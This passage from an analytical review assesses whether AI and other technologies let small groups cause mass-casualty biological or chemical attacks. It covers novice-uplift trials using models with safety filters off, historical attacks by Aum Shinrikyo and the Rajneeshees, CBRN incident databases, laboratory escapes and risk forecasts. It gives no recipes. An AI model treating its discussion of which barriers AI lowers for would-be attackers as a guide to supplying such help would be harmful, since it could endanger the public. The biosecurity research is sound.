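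A score like that comes from testing the model alone, so it does not measure uplift, which is the difference between what a person can do with a tool and what the same person could do without it. If a beginner could have found every answer with a search engine, a model with a perfect score would give no uplift. The questions also come from experts, who know which details matter and use the right terms. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then carry out the advice by hand.

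Zhang and colleagues tested people as well as models, giving 57 biology novices difficult computer-based problems, some with access to several leading models and some with only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had also been scored on four sets of questions, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the models' test scores overstated what these novices could do with their help.

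Zhang and colleagues concluded that more people could now acquire enough rare knowledge to attempt something harmful. Their results support this for explicit knowledge, but the study didn't test practical skills such as keeping cells alive. All the results on the multiple-choice and written tasks also came from just ten participants.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the experiment that had been missing from the dispute over tacit knowledge. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet together with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge,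 Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless virus, and the organisers kept the tasks separate. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

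The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

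Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and the chance of finishing all three core tasks by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but they make a very large average benefit unlikely, at least for these models and users. The fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured in on-screen tasks lies well outside both intervals.

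#### Why the main result is weak evidence of no effect

Too few people finished the core tasks for a trial of this size to reliably detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, while a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people across both groups did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

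The average is also the wrong measure for part of the dispute, because Rees and Joy worried about an unusual person, and an AI model might help most beginners little but a few of them a lot. Hong and colleagues looked for a group that benefited more than others and found no clear one, but they could check this only for cell growing because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. People who used the models more did not do better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

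The trial also poses a problem for the sceptics. More than half of the participants without AI or a teacher managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be a good example of tacit knowledge, a skill that beginners learn from a mentor. But they worked in a fully equipped laboratory with all the supplies in stock, and they didn't need to hide anything or connect the separate tasks into a whole. Hong and colleagues therefore warned against concluding that participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project by themselves.

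#### What it implies for later models

A null result with mid-2025 models cannot show that later models give no uplift. The participants mostly used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and all three companies have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

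The reasons people failed are more useful than the overall result, because they suggest which problems better models could fix. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right things. Better models can correct such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues noted that newer systems built for biology had already reduced them substantially. Other difficulties were visual and manual. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows what careful work looks like. A model that only writes better text would help less with these difficulties, but one that could watch through a camera and correct the user might help a great deal.

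The barrier Vogel described is probably several barriers, and AI is likely to lower some much sooner than others. Only a comparable trial, using newer models and people more practiced with them, could measure how far AI has lowered these barriers.

### Who might want mass harm

Much less has been written about motive. Torres, who had complained that scholars studied the tools and ignored their users, began by asking who would press a world-ending button if everyone on Earth had one. To want human extinction, a person has to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. That rules out most governments and most political terrorists, because they want to change the world and go on living in it. Even a suicide bomber usually hopes that his own people will survive and benefit.

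Torres named five kinds of agent that might still cause such a catastrophe on purpose: idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists, hostile states, and a superintelligent machine acting for itself. The last two fall outside the debate about small groups.

Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), a short version of the typology, compares them to school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before dying. Torres's main example is the Columbine High School massacre of 1999, whose two perpetrators wanted to match the Oklahoma City bombing. Torres thought they would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. This category may have the most potential members, since it requires no movement or doctrine.

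The ecoterrorists Torres had in mind would want to eliminate humanity because they blame it for a mass extinction. Nearly all environmental groups are peaceful, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children, rejects violence. A few individuals have gone further, such as James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and demanded that people stop reproducing. Religious terrorists are dangerous when they believe the world must end before God can save it. Torres found no notable group that wanted to destroy everyone, including itself. Some cults have planned to survive the apocalypse, and others have killed only their own members. Torres expected environmental decline to strengthen both ecological and apocalyptic movements in the coming decades.

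The button helps isolate motive, but it makes the wish look more dangerous than it usually is. Pressing it takes a second, while an actual attack would take months of effort, during which a person may lose interest, get caught or make mistakes. The Columbine attackers had a strong motive and free access to the target, but they lacked skill. Their bombs could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria but failed to explode.

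Torres's test is too strict in another respect, because someone can want a few million people dead without wanting extinction or wanting to die in the attempt. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorted dangerous people by goal instead of motive, and listed four goals: causing extinction, killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, and starting a worldwide war. The number of people who might want catastrophic harm is therefore larger than the number who would press the button, though nobody has a reliable count of either. Contagion deters some of them. Chyba pointed out that a group with a population of its own might hesitate to start an epidemic that could return to kill its supporters, while an apocalyptic group might welcome a global disaster.

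Past attacks are hard to interpret because a low death toll can reflect either restraint or incompetence. Jefferson and colleagues counted three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people, including Aum Shinrikyo's, and described all three as small attacks meant to cause panic and disruption. Chyba and Greninger took the Aum case as proof that some groups are willing to attempt mass murder in a city and had failed only through incompetence. Their reading better fits Aum's aims. If they are right, a lack of skill has held back at least some people who had the motive.

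### Why training may filter out the dangerous

Skilled biologists are probably less likely than average to want mass harm, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Their training takes years, during which they acquire colleagues, an income and a reputation, all of which they would lose by carrying out an attack. Supervisors get many chances to notice that something is wrong. A wish to kill large numbers of people may also not last through a degree and a doctorate, particularly if it began as rage or despair. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, and none of the three attacks that Jefferson and colleagues list came from them.

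If that is right, technology that removes the need for training also removes the filter, so it raises both the number of capable people and the share of them who want mass harm. In the example at the start of this section, 100,000 people are capable and each has a one in ten million chance of wanting mass harm, so the expected number with both is 0.01. Suppose that new tools make 100 million ordinary people capable, and that one in a million of them wants mass harm. The expected number rises to 100, which is a ten-thousandfold increase, although the number of capable people has grown only a thousandfold.

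Chyba's comparison with script kiddies reflected his worry about careless, mischievous or hateful people who would never have had the patience to learn the science. By the same reasoning, an AI model that lets beginners skip the training removes the barrier that filters out such people, while a model that helps trained researchers work faster leaves it in place.

The filter may not be very strong. According to a study that Torres cites, the largest group in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, consisted of well-educated and technologically literate men. Al-Qaeda had at least one microbiologist with a doctorate working on its biological programme. Both examples fit Rees's warning about technical education. A determined group can also send a member to university or recruit a graduate.

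The filter would not vanish completely even if training became unnecessary. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, although they were paid by the hour and could expect a bonus for completing the study. Laboratory work is slow and often fails for no obvious reason, and a person working alone and in secret would have to put up with that for much longer. Someone who would press a button on impulse is unlikely to still be at work three months later, though hatred can make people persistent.

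### Insiders

Most of this does not apply to people who already work with dangerous materials. They have the training and lawful access, so they need only a motive, which can develop long after they were last screened. If the investigators were right, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from such a person. Insiders' tacit knowledge also removes much of the protection that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. Insiders may be few, but one who turns hostile is far more likely to succeed than a hostile beginner.

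But one insider seldom has all the skills needed. Tucker noted that state programmes needed teams of specialists in several fields. Someone doing illicit work in a legitimate laboratory would also find it hard to repeat a failed procedure until it worked, because colleagues might ask what it was for. A terrorist group could try to bribe or coerce several scientists, but Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought that such a team would have trouble adapting its methods to a new place and that its members might refuse to work together.

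AI could help an insider more than it helped the beginners whom Hong and colleagues studied. Experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, which Hong and colleagues suggested as a reason why AI has sped up trained researchers' work but done so little for novices. A biologist who has one necessary specialism but lacks three others might get from a model the advice that once required three colleagues, and a trial with novices cannot detect that help.

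## Attempts and near misses on record

Several groups have tried to use biological or chemical weapons without a state's help, and some had both trained scientists and plenty of money. None came close to killing a million people. Some never wanted mass deaths, while others tried to cause them and failed.

### The Rajneeshees

In the early 1980s, thousands of followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh lived on a ranch in Oregon. Some of their leaders hoped to win control of the county government in the November 1984 election by making other voters too ill to vote. That autumn they tested the plan by contaminating food with salmonella at ten restaurants in a nearby town. At least 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died, and the group never carried out the larger attack.

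The ranch had its own medical laboratory, and the trial run worked more or less as the planners intended. They wanted to make voters sick, and salmonella seldom kills healthy adults, so the lack of deaths is poor evidence of what they could have done if they had wanted to kill. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. They learned the truth a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them.

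### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum was a cult that wanted to kill people. It had grown from a Tokyo yoga studio to about 10,000 members in Japan, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse that only its members would survive. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek traces the cult's decision to bring about the apocalypse to 1990, when it spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes.

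The cult's biological programme is the most extensive known outside a government. The man who ran it had done doctoral work in virology, another senior member was a physician, and the cult was willing to spend millions on unconventional weapons. About a dozen people from the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

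In 1990, cult members spread what they hoped was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, although it had already shown no effect in tests on mice. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. In 1993 the cult tried again, first with anthrax and then with the toxin, and again harmed nobody, even though several members accidentally inhaled the anthrax material. The police collected samples that year after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack.

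Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful organism. Even if it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the organism, and its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. The cult's methods of spreading the material were also so crude that few outsiders would have fallen ill.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In 1994 its members released sarin to try to kill the judges in a lawsuit over one of its business disputes. A change of wind saved the judges but carried the gas to an apartment block, where it killed eight people, as Fox News reported. On 20 March 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* puts the death toll at 12, while Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts it at 13.

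Counts of the injured differ much more, from just over 1,000 to more than 5,500. Figures in *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) explain most of the gap. Some 5,510 people went to medical facilities, but doctors classed 4,400 of them as "worried well" and sent them home. The attack could have killed far more people, but the cult had made the sarin in a hurry because its leaders expected a police raid, and it had only a crude way of releasing it.

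#### Two readings of the failure

The terrorism researcher William Rosenau argued in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that mass-casualty bioterrorism must be harder than people often claimed, because Aum had failed at it despite having so much money, dedication and motivation. He also thought cults might be particularly bad at this work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere does not encourage sound scientific judgement. The ignored mouse tests fit that explanation well, which implies that the fanaticism that motivates a cult to attack also makes it less able to develop the weapons.

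Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. The team published its report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, in 2011 and revised it in a second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Danzig drew the less comforting lesson that a persistent group may eventually succeed. He compared its attempts to Russian roulette, in which a player may fire several blanks "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded".

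They disagreed less about biology than this suggests. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that chemical weapons are more accessible, since a trained chemist can follow a recipe but growing bacteria takes hands-on experience. They disagreed mainly about what to infer from repeated failure. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a group that makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But if the group uses a harmless organism every time, the fourteenth attempt is no more dangerous than the first. Persistence helps a group that can find out why it failed, and Aum was bad at that.

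Persistence also takes time, and Aum had five years, largely because the police were slow. They disrupted the programme once, by accident, when they arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in the autumn of 1990. The cult expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume serious biological work until 1992. A group under closer watch would have had fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

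One failed programme doesn't show how likely such programmes are to succeed, because a programme with an 80% chance of success would still fail one time in five. Aum's case is informative mainly because investigators know a good deal about why it failed, and a better-run group could avoid some of its mistakes.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American media offices and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ackerman and Jacome describe the anthrax as sophisticated but the method of spreading it, by envelope, as unsophisticated.

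The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former army laboratory scientist, whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars in a settlement. It then turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that Ivins acted alone and closed the case in 2010. A year later, a scientific committee reviewing the FBI's laboratory evidence found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The department also had circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory, but no court tested it. Ackerman and Jacome treat his guilt as settled, which goes further than the public evidence allows.

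If Ivins did it, the case shows that one person with decades of experience and a government laboratory could make a dangerous agent without help. If he didn't, someone else with comparable skill has escaped detection. Either way, the person who made it was not an amateur. The sender also may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible, since some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on.

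### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's statements leave less doubt about motive. In 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and a few years later a sympathetic cleric ruled that Muslims had the right to kill up to four million Americans. Few other extremists have named a catastrophic death toll.

Bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in 1999 that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. According to Bleek, Asahara had decided after his own failures that the Americans exaggerated the danger in such warnings to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

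Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with scientific training, and set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan. The work stopped after about two years, when the group lost its refuge in the American invasion at the end of 2001. There is no firm public evidence that the group ever had a disease-causing strain of anthrax. The effort was much smaller than Aum's and was cut short, so it is weak evidence of what al-Qaeda could have done with five or ten undisturbed years.

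Al-Qaeda was not much more successful with chemicals. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) lists 16 chemical incidents involving the group between 1990 and 2020, but does not include it in the accompanying list of the organisations that used chemicals most often, for which two uses were enough. Al-Qaeda had less reason to spend years on a weapon that might not work because it could use hijacked airliners instead.

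### What the databases count

The most extensive public record is a University of Maryland database called POICN, short for Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors. It includes events in which people plot to use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, try to obtain one, possess one or use one. It excludes crimes with no ideological motive and "protoplots", such as buying a manual or hiring a scientist, which do not show a clear intent to acquire a weapon.

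The list therefore mixes very different events, counting an attack on an abortion clinic and an attempt to buy nuclear material as one event each. The researchers mark the more serious cases as "heightened interest", but a case needs only one of four features to qualify: five casualties, a recognised warfare agent, material for a nuclear bomb or a moderately sophisticated way of delivering the agent.

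Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, summarised the latest update of the database, which covers 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Attackers used or tried to use a weapon in 284 of them. In the other 309, the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved biological agents. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. The last radiological attack was in 2009. About 3% of all events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material.

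Binder could confirm 546 deaths from the agents themselves in the 284 attacks. The true number is probably higher, because there isn't enough published information about 28 of the attacks to tell whether the agents killed anyone. The September 11 hijackers killed more than five times as many people. Only 65 of the 284 attacks (23%) definitely killed anyone. They killed an average of about eight people each, roughly twice the average for all deadly terrorist attacks in the data that Clauset and colleagues used. When these weapons kill at all, they can be somewhat deadlier than ordinary ones, but no attack on the list came close to killing a million people.

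Ackerman and Jacome concluded that no non-state actor had clearly carried out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. They defined such an attack as one that causes more harm than all but the largest conventional attacks, a much lower threshold than a million deaths. Their three closest cases were the Tokyo attack, a 1996 poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia with hundreds of casualties, and the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. The company blamed a saboteur, but most other accounts blame neglected safety. If the company was right, one resentful employee killed far more people than the "several hundred" that Kevin Kelly took to be the limit for a single killer, and did so by damaging a large industrial plant, which needs no advance in weapons technology.

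#### Fewer attacks, mostly in wars

Events have become less common since about 2000, apart from a few surges, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Most of the surges have a local explanation. Aum accounts for the one in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for the one in 2007, and Islamic State for the one from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency, and since 2021 every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia. Insurgents often have territory, money and time, so they are more like small armies than the loners Rees warned about.

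Ackerman and Jacome, using data up to 2016, thought the threat was not shrinking, because the share of cases that raised serious concern had risen from 47% before 2011 to 70% afterwards. But a share can rise while the number of serious cases falls, and their data ended at the height of Islamic State's chemical attacks. The long decline counts against the expectation that new technology would produce steady growth in attempts. It does not rule out a small number of more capable attackers, who would barely affect a count of events.

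#### Lone actors

START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, an earlier analysis, covered 458 events from 1990 to 2011. Lone actors, a category that included small independent cells, accounted for 14% of the perpetrators. About 51% of the events involving them ended in an attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations. Lauren Pinson, one of the researchers, said that lone actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

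Individuals tend to choose easier projects, which may explain the difference between 51% and 42% without their being more competent. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) found that individuals' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of organisations, and that individuals mostly fitted their ambitions to their abilities. Failed solo projects may also leave less trace, since nobody else knows about them.

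That finding is reassuring about the past, but less so about a future in which people are more capable. If people plan small attacks because they know they cannot carry out larger ones, a tool that makes larger attacks possible may also lead them to plan those. The small scale of past plots therefore does not show that the plotters would have refused a more destructive weapon.

The record looks worse when it includes ordinary criminals. In a separate database of individuals, Binder found 12 people who had each killed at least five others with CBRN materials while working alone. They killed 203 people in total. All 12 had criminal motives, such as a grudge, rather than ideological ones, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Records of terrorism therefore omit some of the deadliest individuals, including the sort Rees described, who have no cause to promote. Still, none of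 the 12 used a method comparable to starting a pandemic, and they killed an average of about 17 people each.

The same database provides weak evidence against the idea that long training filters out dangerous people. Of the 148 people whose education Binder could establish, 54 had done some postgraduate study, and medicine was the most common field. The evidence is weak because the education of another 393 is unknown, and newspapers are more likely to mention a suspect's education if he is a doctor.

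### Near misses

A *near miss* is a plot, failed attack or accident that could have caused far greater harm than it did. Almost any failure fits that definition if we imagine enough changes, so it helps to ask how many things would have had to go differently. Aum's sarin attack could have killed many more people if the cult had spent more time on it. Its biological attacks were not very close to succeeding, because they would have needed a different organism, better production and better delivery.

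#### Failed attacks

Conventional attacks have come closer than biological ones to killing large numbers of people. In 1993 Ramzi Yousef and a few accomplices set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. Yousef hoped that one tower would fall onto the other and kill tens of thousands of people, still far fewer than a million. Both towers stood, and six people died. Ackerman and Jacome name Yousef and Ivins as the two individuals who have come closest to being "superempowered".

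#### Interrupted plots

Police have stopped many plots, though it is often hard to tell how dangerous they were. In 2017, Islamic State directed a cell in Sydney that considered a chemical attack, gave it up, and then tried and failed to put a bomb on an airliner. The cell had returned to the chemical plan when the authorities intervened. Binder found 32 cases in which people are known to have abandoned a CBRN plot, and in at least 12 of those cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. Making these weapons harder to obtain can therefore save lives even if it doesn't prevent violence.

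The cases reported in 2025 and 2026 are small. In May 2025 a man who thought that people should not be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. He resembles the people Torres worried about more closely than almost anyone else in the recent record, but he used a car bomb. In November, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor they accused of preparing ricin, a plant toxin, for a terrorist attack.

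Phillips (2026) reported in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* that a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man in October 2026 for possessing ricin. He had already been convicted of a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge, according to Salley (2026) in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*. The ricin charges are unproven. If they are true, his hostility lasted through a prison sentence, which counts against the hope that such motives usually fade. But ricin is not contagious, and nobody could plausibly kill a million people with it.

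#### Laboratory escapes

Accidents have come much closer to catastrophe than attacks have. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread in China and the Soviet Union, and then around the world. Its genes had hardly changed, and they would have mutated if it had kept circulating among people, so most researchers think somebody had kept it frozen and that it escaped through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. It killed about 700,000 people, according to a widely cited estimate. The toll would probably have been higher if many older people had not already been immune.

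Other escapes did less damage. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2004 researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one before health workers contained it by tracing and isolating contacts.

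If the usual explanation of the 1977 epidemic is right, one accident killed over a thousand times as many people as all the CBRN attacks in Binder's database. That supports Rees's decision to count error together with terror. But the people who let these agents escape already had them through their work for governments, universities or vaccine makers, so the accidents do not show that a small group could obtain one.

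#### A near miss in computing

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two serious flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that had been in the software for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to work out how an attacker could exploit them. The team told the PHP Foundation, which spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to install the fixes before the public announcement on 21 October.

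The secret mostly held, and the wave of break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not follow at once. Some attackers got in early, though. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. Arghire wrote of mass activity soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no successful attacks on a large scale. Both can be right, because attackers can try thousands of servers and break into few of them.

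By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Successful prevention often leaves this doubt, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the hosts had not acted. Whittaker thought luck had also played a part, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and many servers still lacked the fix.

The case supports one part of the argument about small groups, since a few people with AI turned bugs that experts had dismissed into a threat to most of the web. This time they were on the side of the defenders, who had months to prepare, much as Kurzweil had hoped. The case is much weaker evidence that a small group could cause mass death. Breaking into a website may expose data or shut down a business, but killing large numbers of people that way would take a long chain of further failures.

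### What an absence proves

No non-state actor is known to have killed a million people in a deliberate attack. The simplest way to use that fact is to estimate how high the yearly chance of such an attack could have been before its absence would be very surprising.

If the chance of such an attack is q in every year, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − q)^50. By convention, statisticians often treat a value of q as too high if it would produce 50 years without an attack less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − q)^50 equal to 0.05 gives a q of about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper limit. Dividing three by the number of years approximates this limit and gives 6%.

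| Years without an event | 95% upper limit on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The true chance may be far below the limit. Fifty quiet years would happen about 61% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, and about 95% of the time if it were 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure only slightly. At a million deaths per attack, a yearly chance of 1% means 10,000 expected deaths a year, and 0.1% means 1,000. Nobody can show from the quiet record alone that the risk is small enough to ignore.

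The record counts heavily against the most alarming predictions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum's attack, several senior figures expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. An average wait of five years means a yearly chance of roughly 20%, which would make the chance of 25 years without an attack less than 1 in 200. An average wait of ten years is harder to dismiss, since the chance of 25 years without an attack would then be about 7%.

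All of this assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which Joy, Rees and their successors denied. If the rate had doubled every ten years, the same 50 quiet years would put the upper limit at about 19% for the most recent year. If a new technology had changed the situation completely three years ago, only those three years would count, and the upper limit would be 63%. A quiet record is no evidence about the chance of human extinction, because an attack that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

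#### What the record leaves out

The Maryland researchers use only public sources. Governments may keep an interrupted plot secret to protect informants, and many countries publish little about their trials. More than a third of the individuals in Binder's database operated in the United States, probably in large part because American courts are unusually open. Official reports can also inflate the count. China reported 22 events in 1998, all of which it attributed to one group, and only two in all the other years from 1990 to 2024.

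Some recorded cases were hoaxes or false alarms. After the anthrax letters, people mailed thousands of envelopes of harmless powder. In January 2003, British officials announced that police had found traces of ricin in a London flat, and ministers cited the discovery as evidence of the terrorist threat. Later tests found no ricin there, although a court convicted one of the suspects of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons.

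Undetected failures probably matter more. Aum's biological attacks stayed unknown for years, and Binder's team is still finding old events to add. If many attempts have failed without anyone noticing, more people have tried than the databases suggest, but a smaller share of them have succeeded. In the earlier formula, p goes up and s goes down. The past rate of catastrophes is unchanged, because nobody could overlook a million deaths. But the difference matters for the future, because a technology that raises s would help more would-be attackers.

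People could, however, mistake the cause of those deaths. For a year, officials in Oregon blamed bad kitchen hygiene for the illnesses caused by the Rajneeshees' attack, and the origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute. Someone who started an epidemic and said nothing might never appear in a database of attacks.

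## Forecasts and estimates of the risk

The period without a catastrophe is too short to measure a small yearly chance of one, so every estimate relies partly on judgement. The earliest forecasts are now old enough to compare with events. Their accuracy depends heavily on their wording, because "an attack" can mean a poisoned letter that harms nobody.

### Forecasts of the 2000s

In *Our Final Century*, Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would survive to the end of the century. Ostertag's *Better Long* (2020) lists the threats he had in mind as nuclear war, terrorism, scientific error and environmental catastrophe, so a war between governments could fulfil the forecast without any small group being involved. Nobody can score the forecast before 2100, and civilisation's survival since 2003 is only weak evidence against it. Even odds over 97 years correspond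 to a constant yearly risk of about 0.7%, which would still give civilisation an 85% chance of reaching 2026.

In 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of security experts. They estimated a 50% likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack within five years, according to Righetti (2025) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks within that period, in 2007, but nothing close to a catastrophe happened. People who quote the 50% as a forecast of mass death are judging the experts on a much larger event than the one Righetti describes.

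The commission of 2008 thought it "more likely than not that a weapon of mass destruction will be used" by terrorists somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". That condition makes the forecast hard to refute, since governments did take some action. No terrorist used a nuclear weapon in those five years, and no biological attack caused mass casualties. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed ricin to President Obama and a senator, neither of whom was hurt. American law counts a weapon containing a toxin as a weapon of mass destruction, so the forecast arguably came true in the legal sense, though the commissioners plainly had something worse in mind.

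Neither outcome can prove a forecast near 50% wrong, and three forecasts are too few to tell whether the forecasters were generally too pessimistic. Neither of the two forecasts whose deadlines have passed gave a probability for deaths in the millions, so both are poor evidence about catastrophic harm, however one scores them.

### The wager between Rees and Pinker

Rees's bet with Pinker had a firmer threshold of a million casualties from a single biological attack or accident within six months. The rule for counting them, which Ostertag quotes, was to take the highest figure from a short list of health authorities, including the World Health Organization (WHO). In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Matt Ridley quotes Rees's argument that by 2020 "thousands — even millions — of people" would be able to cause a biological disaster.

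Pinker thought commentators had an incentive to be gloomy, because people regard pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. In the article he wrote with Rees in 2021, he gave the "Y2K bug" as an example of a doomsday prediction that had not come true. He also argued from base rates that if an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, it is unlikely to happen soon.

That argument is stronger for attacks than for accidents. Pinker listed the Rajneeshee attack, the anthrax letters and the Soviet anthrax leak, which together killed fewer than a hundred people, but he left out the influenza of 1977. If that was a bioerror, something close to Rees's event had already happened.

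Pinker's other main argument was that few people are eager for senseless destruction. If many were, he reasoned, every city would have daily bombings and sabotage. He added that only a fraction of those few have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen, and that complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replied that many years of gradual progress can hide the danger of one sudden loss, much as a crash can wipe out years of gains in a financial market. They were partly addressing different questions, since Pinker was describing how rare the event would be and Rees how bad.

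Even if Pinker had won, we would have learned little about the yearly risk. If that risk had been constant, with a 50% chance of such an event from 2003 to 2020, the chance of one in the last four years would have been only about 14%, so someone who bet against it in 2017 would probably have won.

#### How Covid-19 left the bet open

Covid-19 passed the threshold. According to The Spectator, it had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory, and Pinker if it had come from an animal. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men put off settling the bet.

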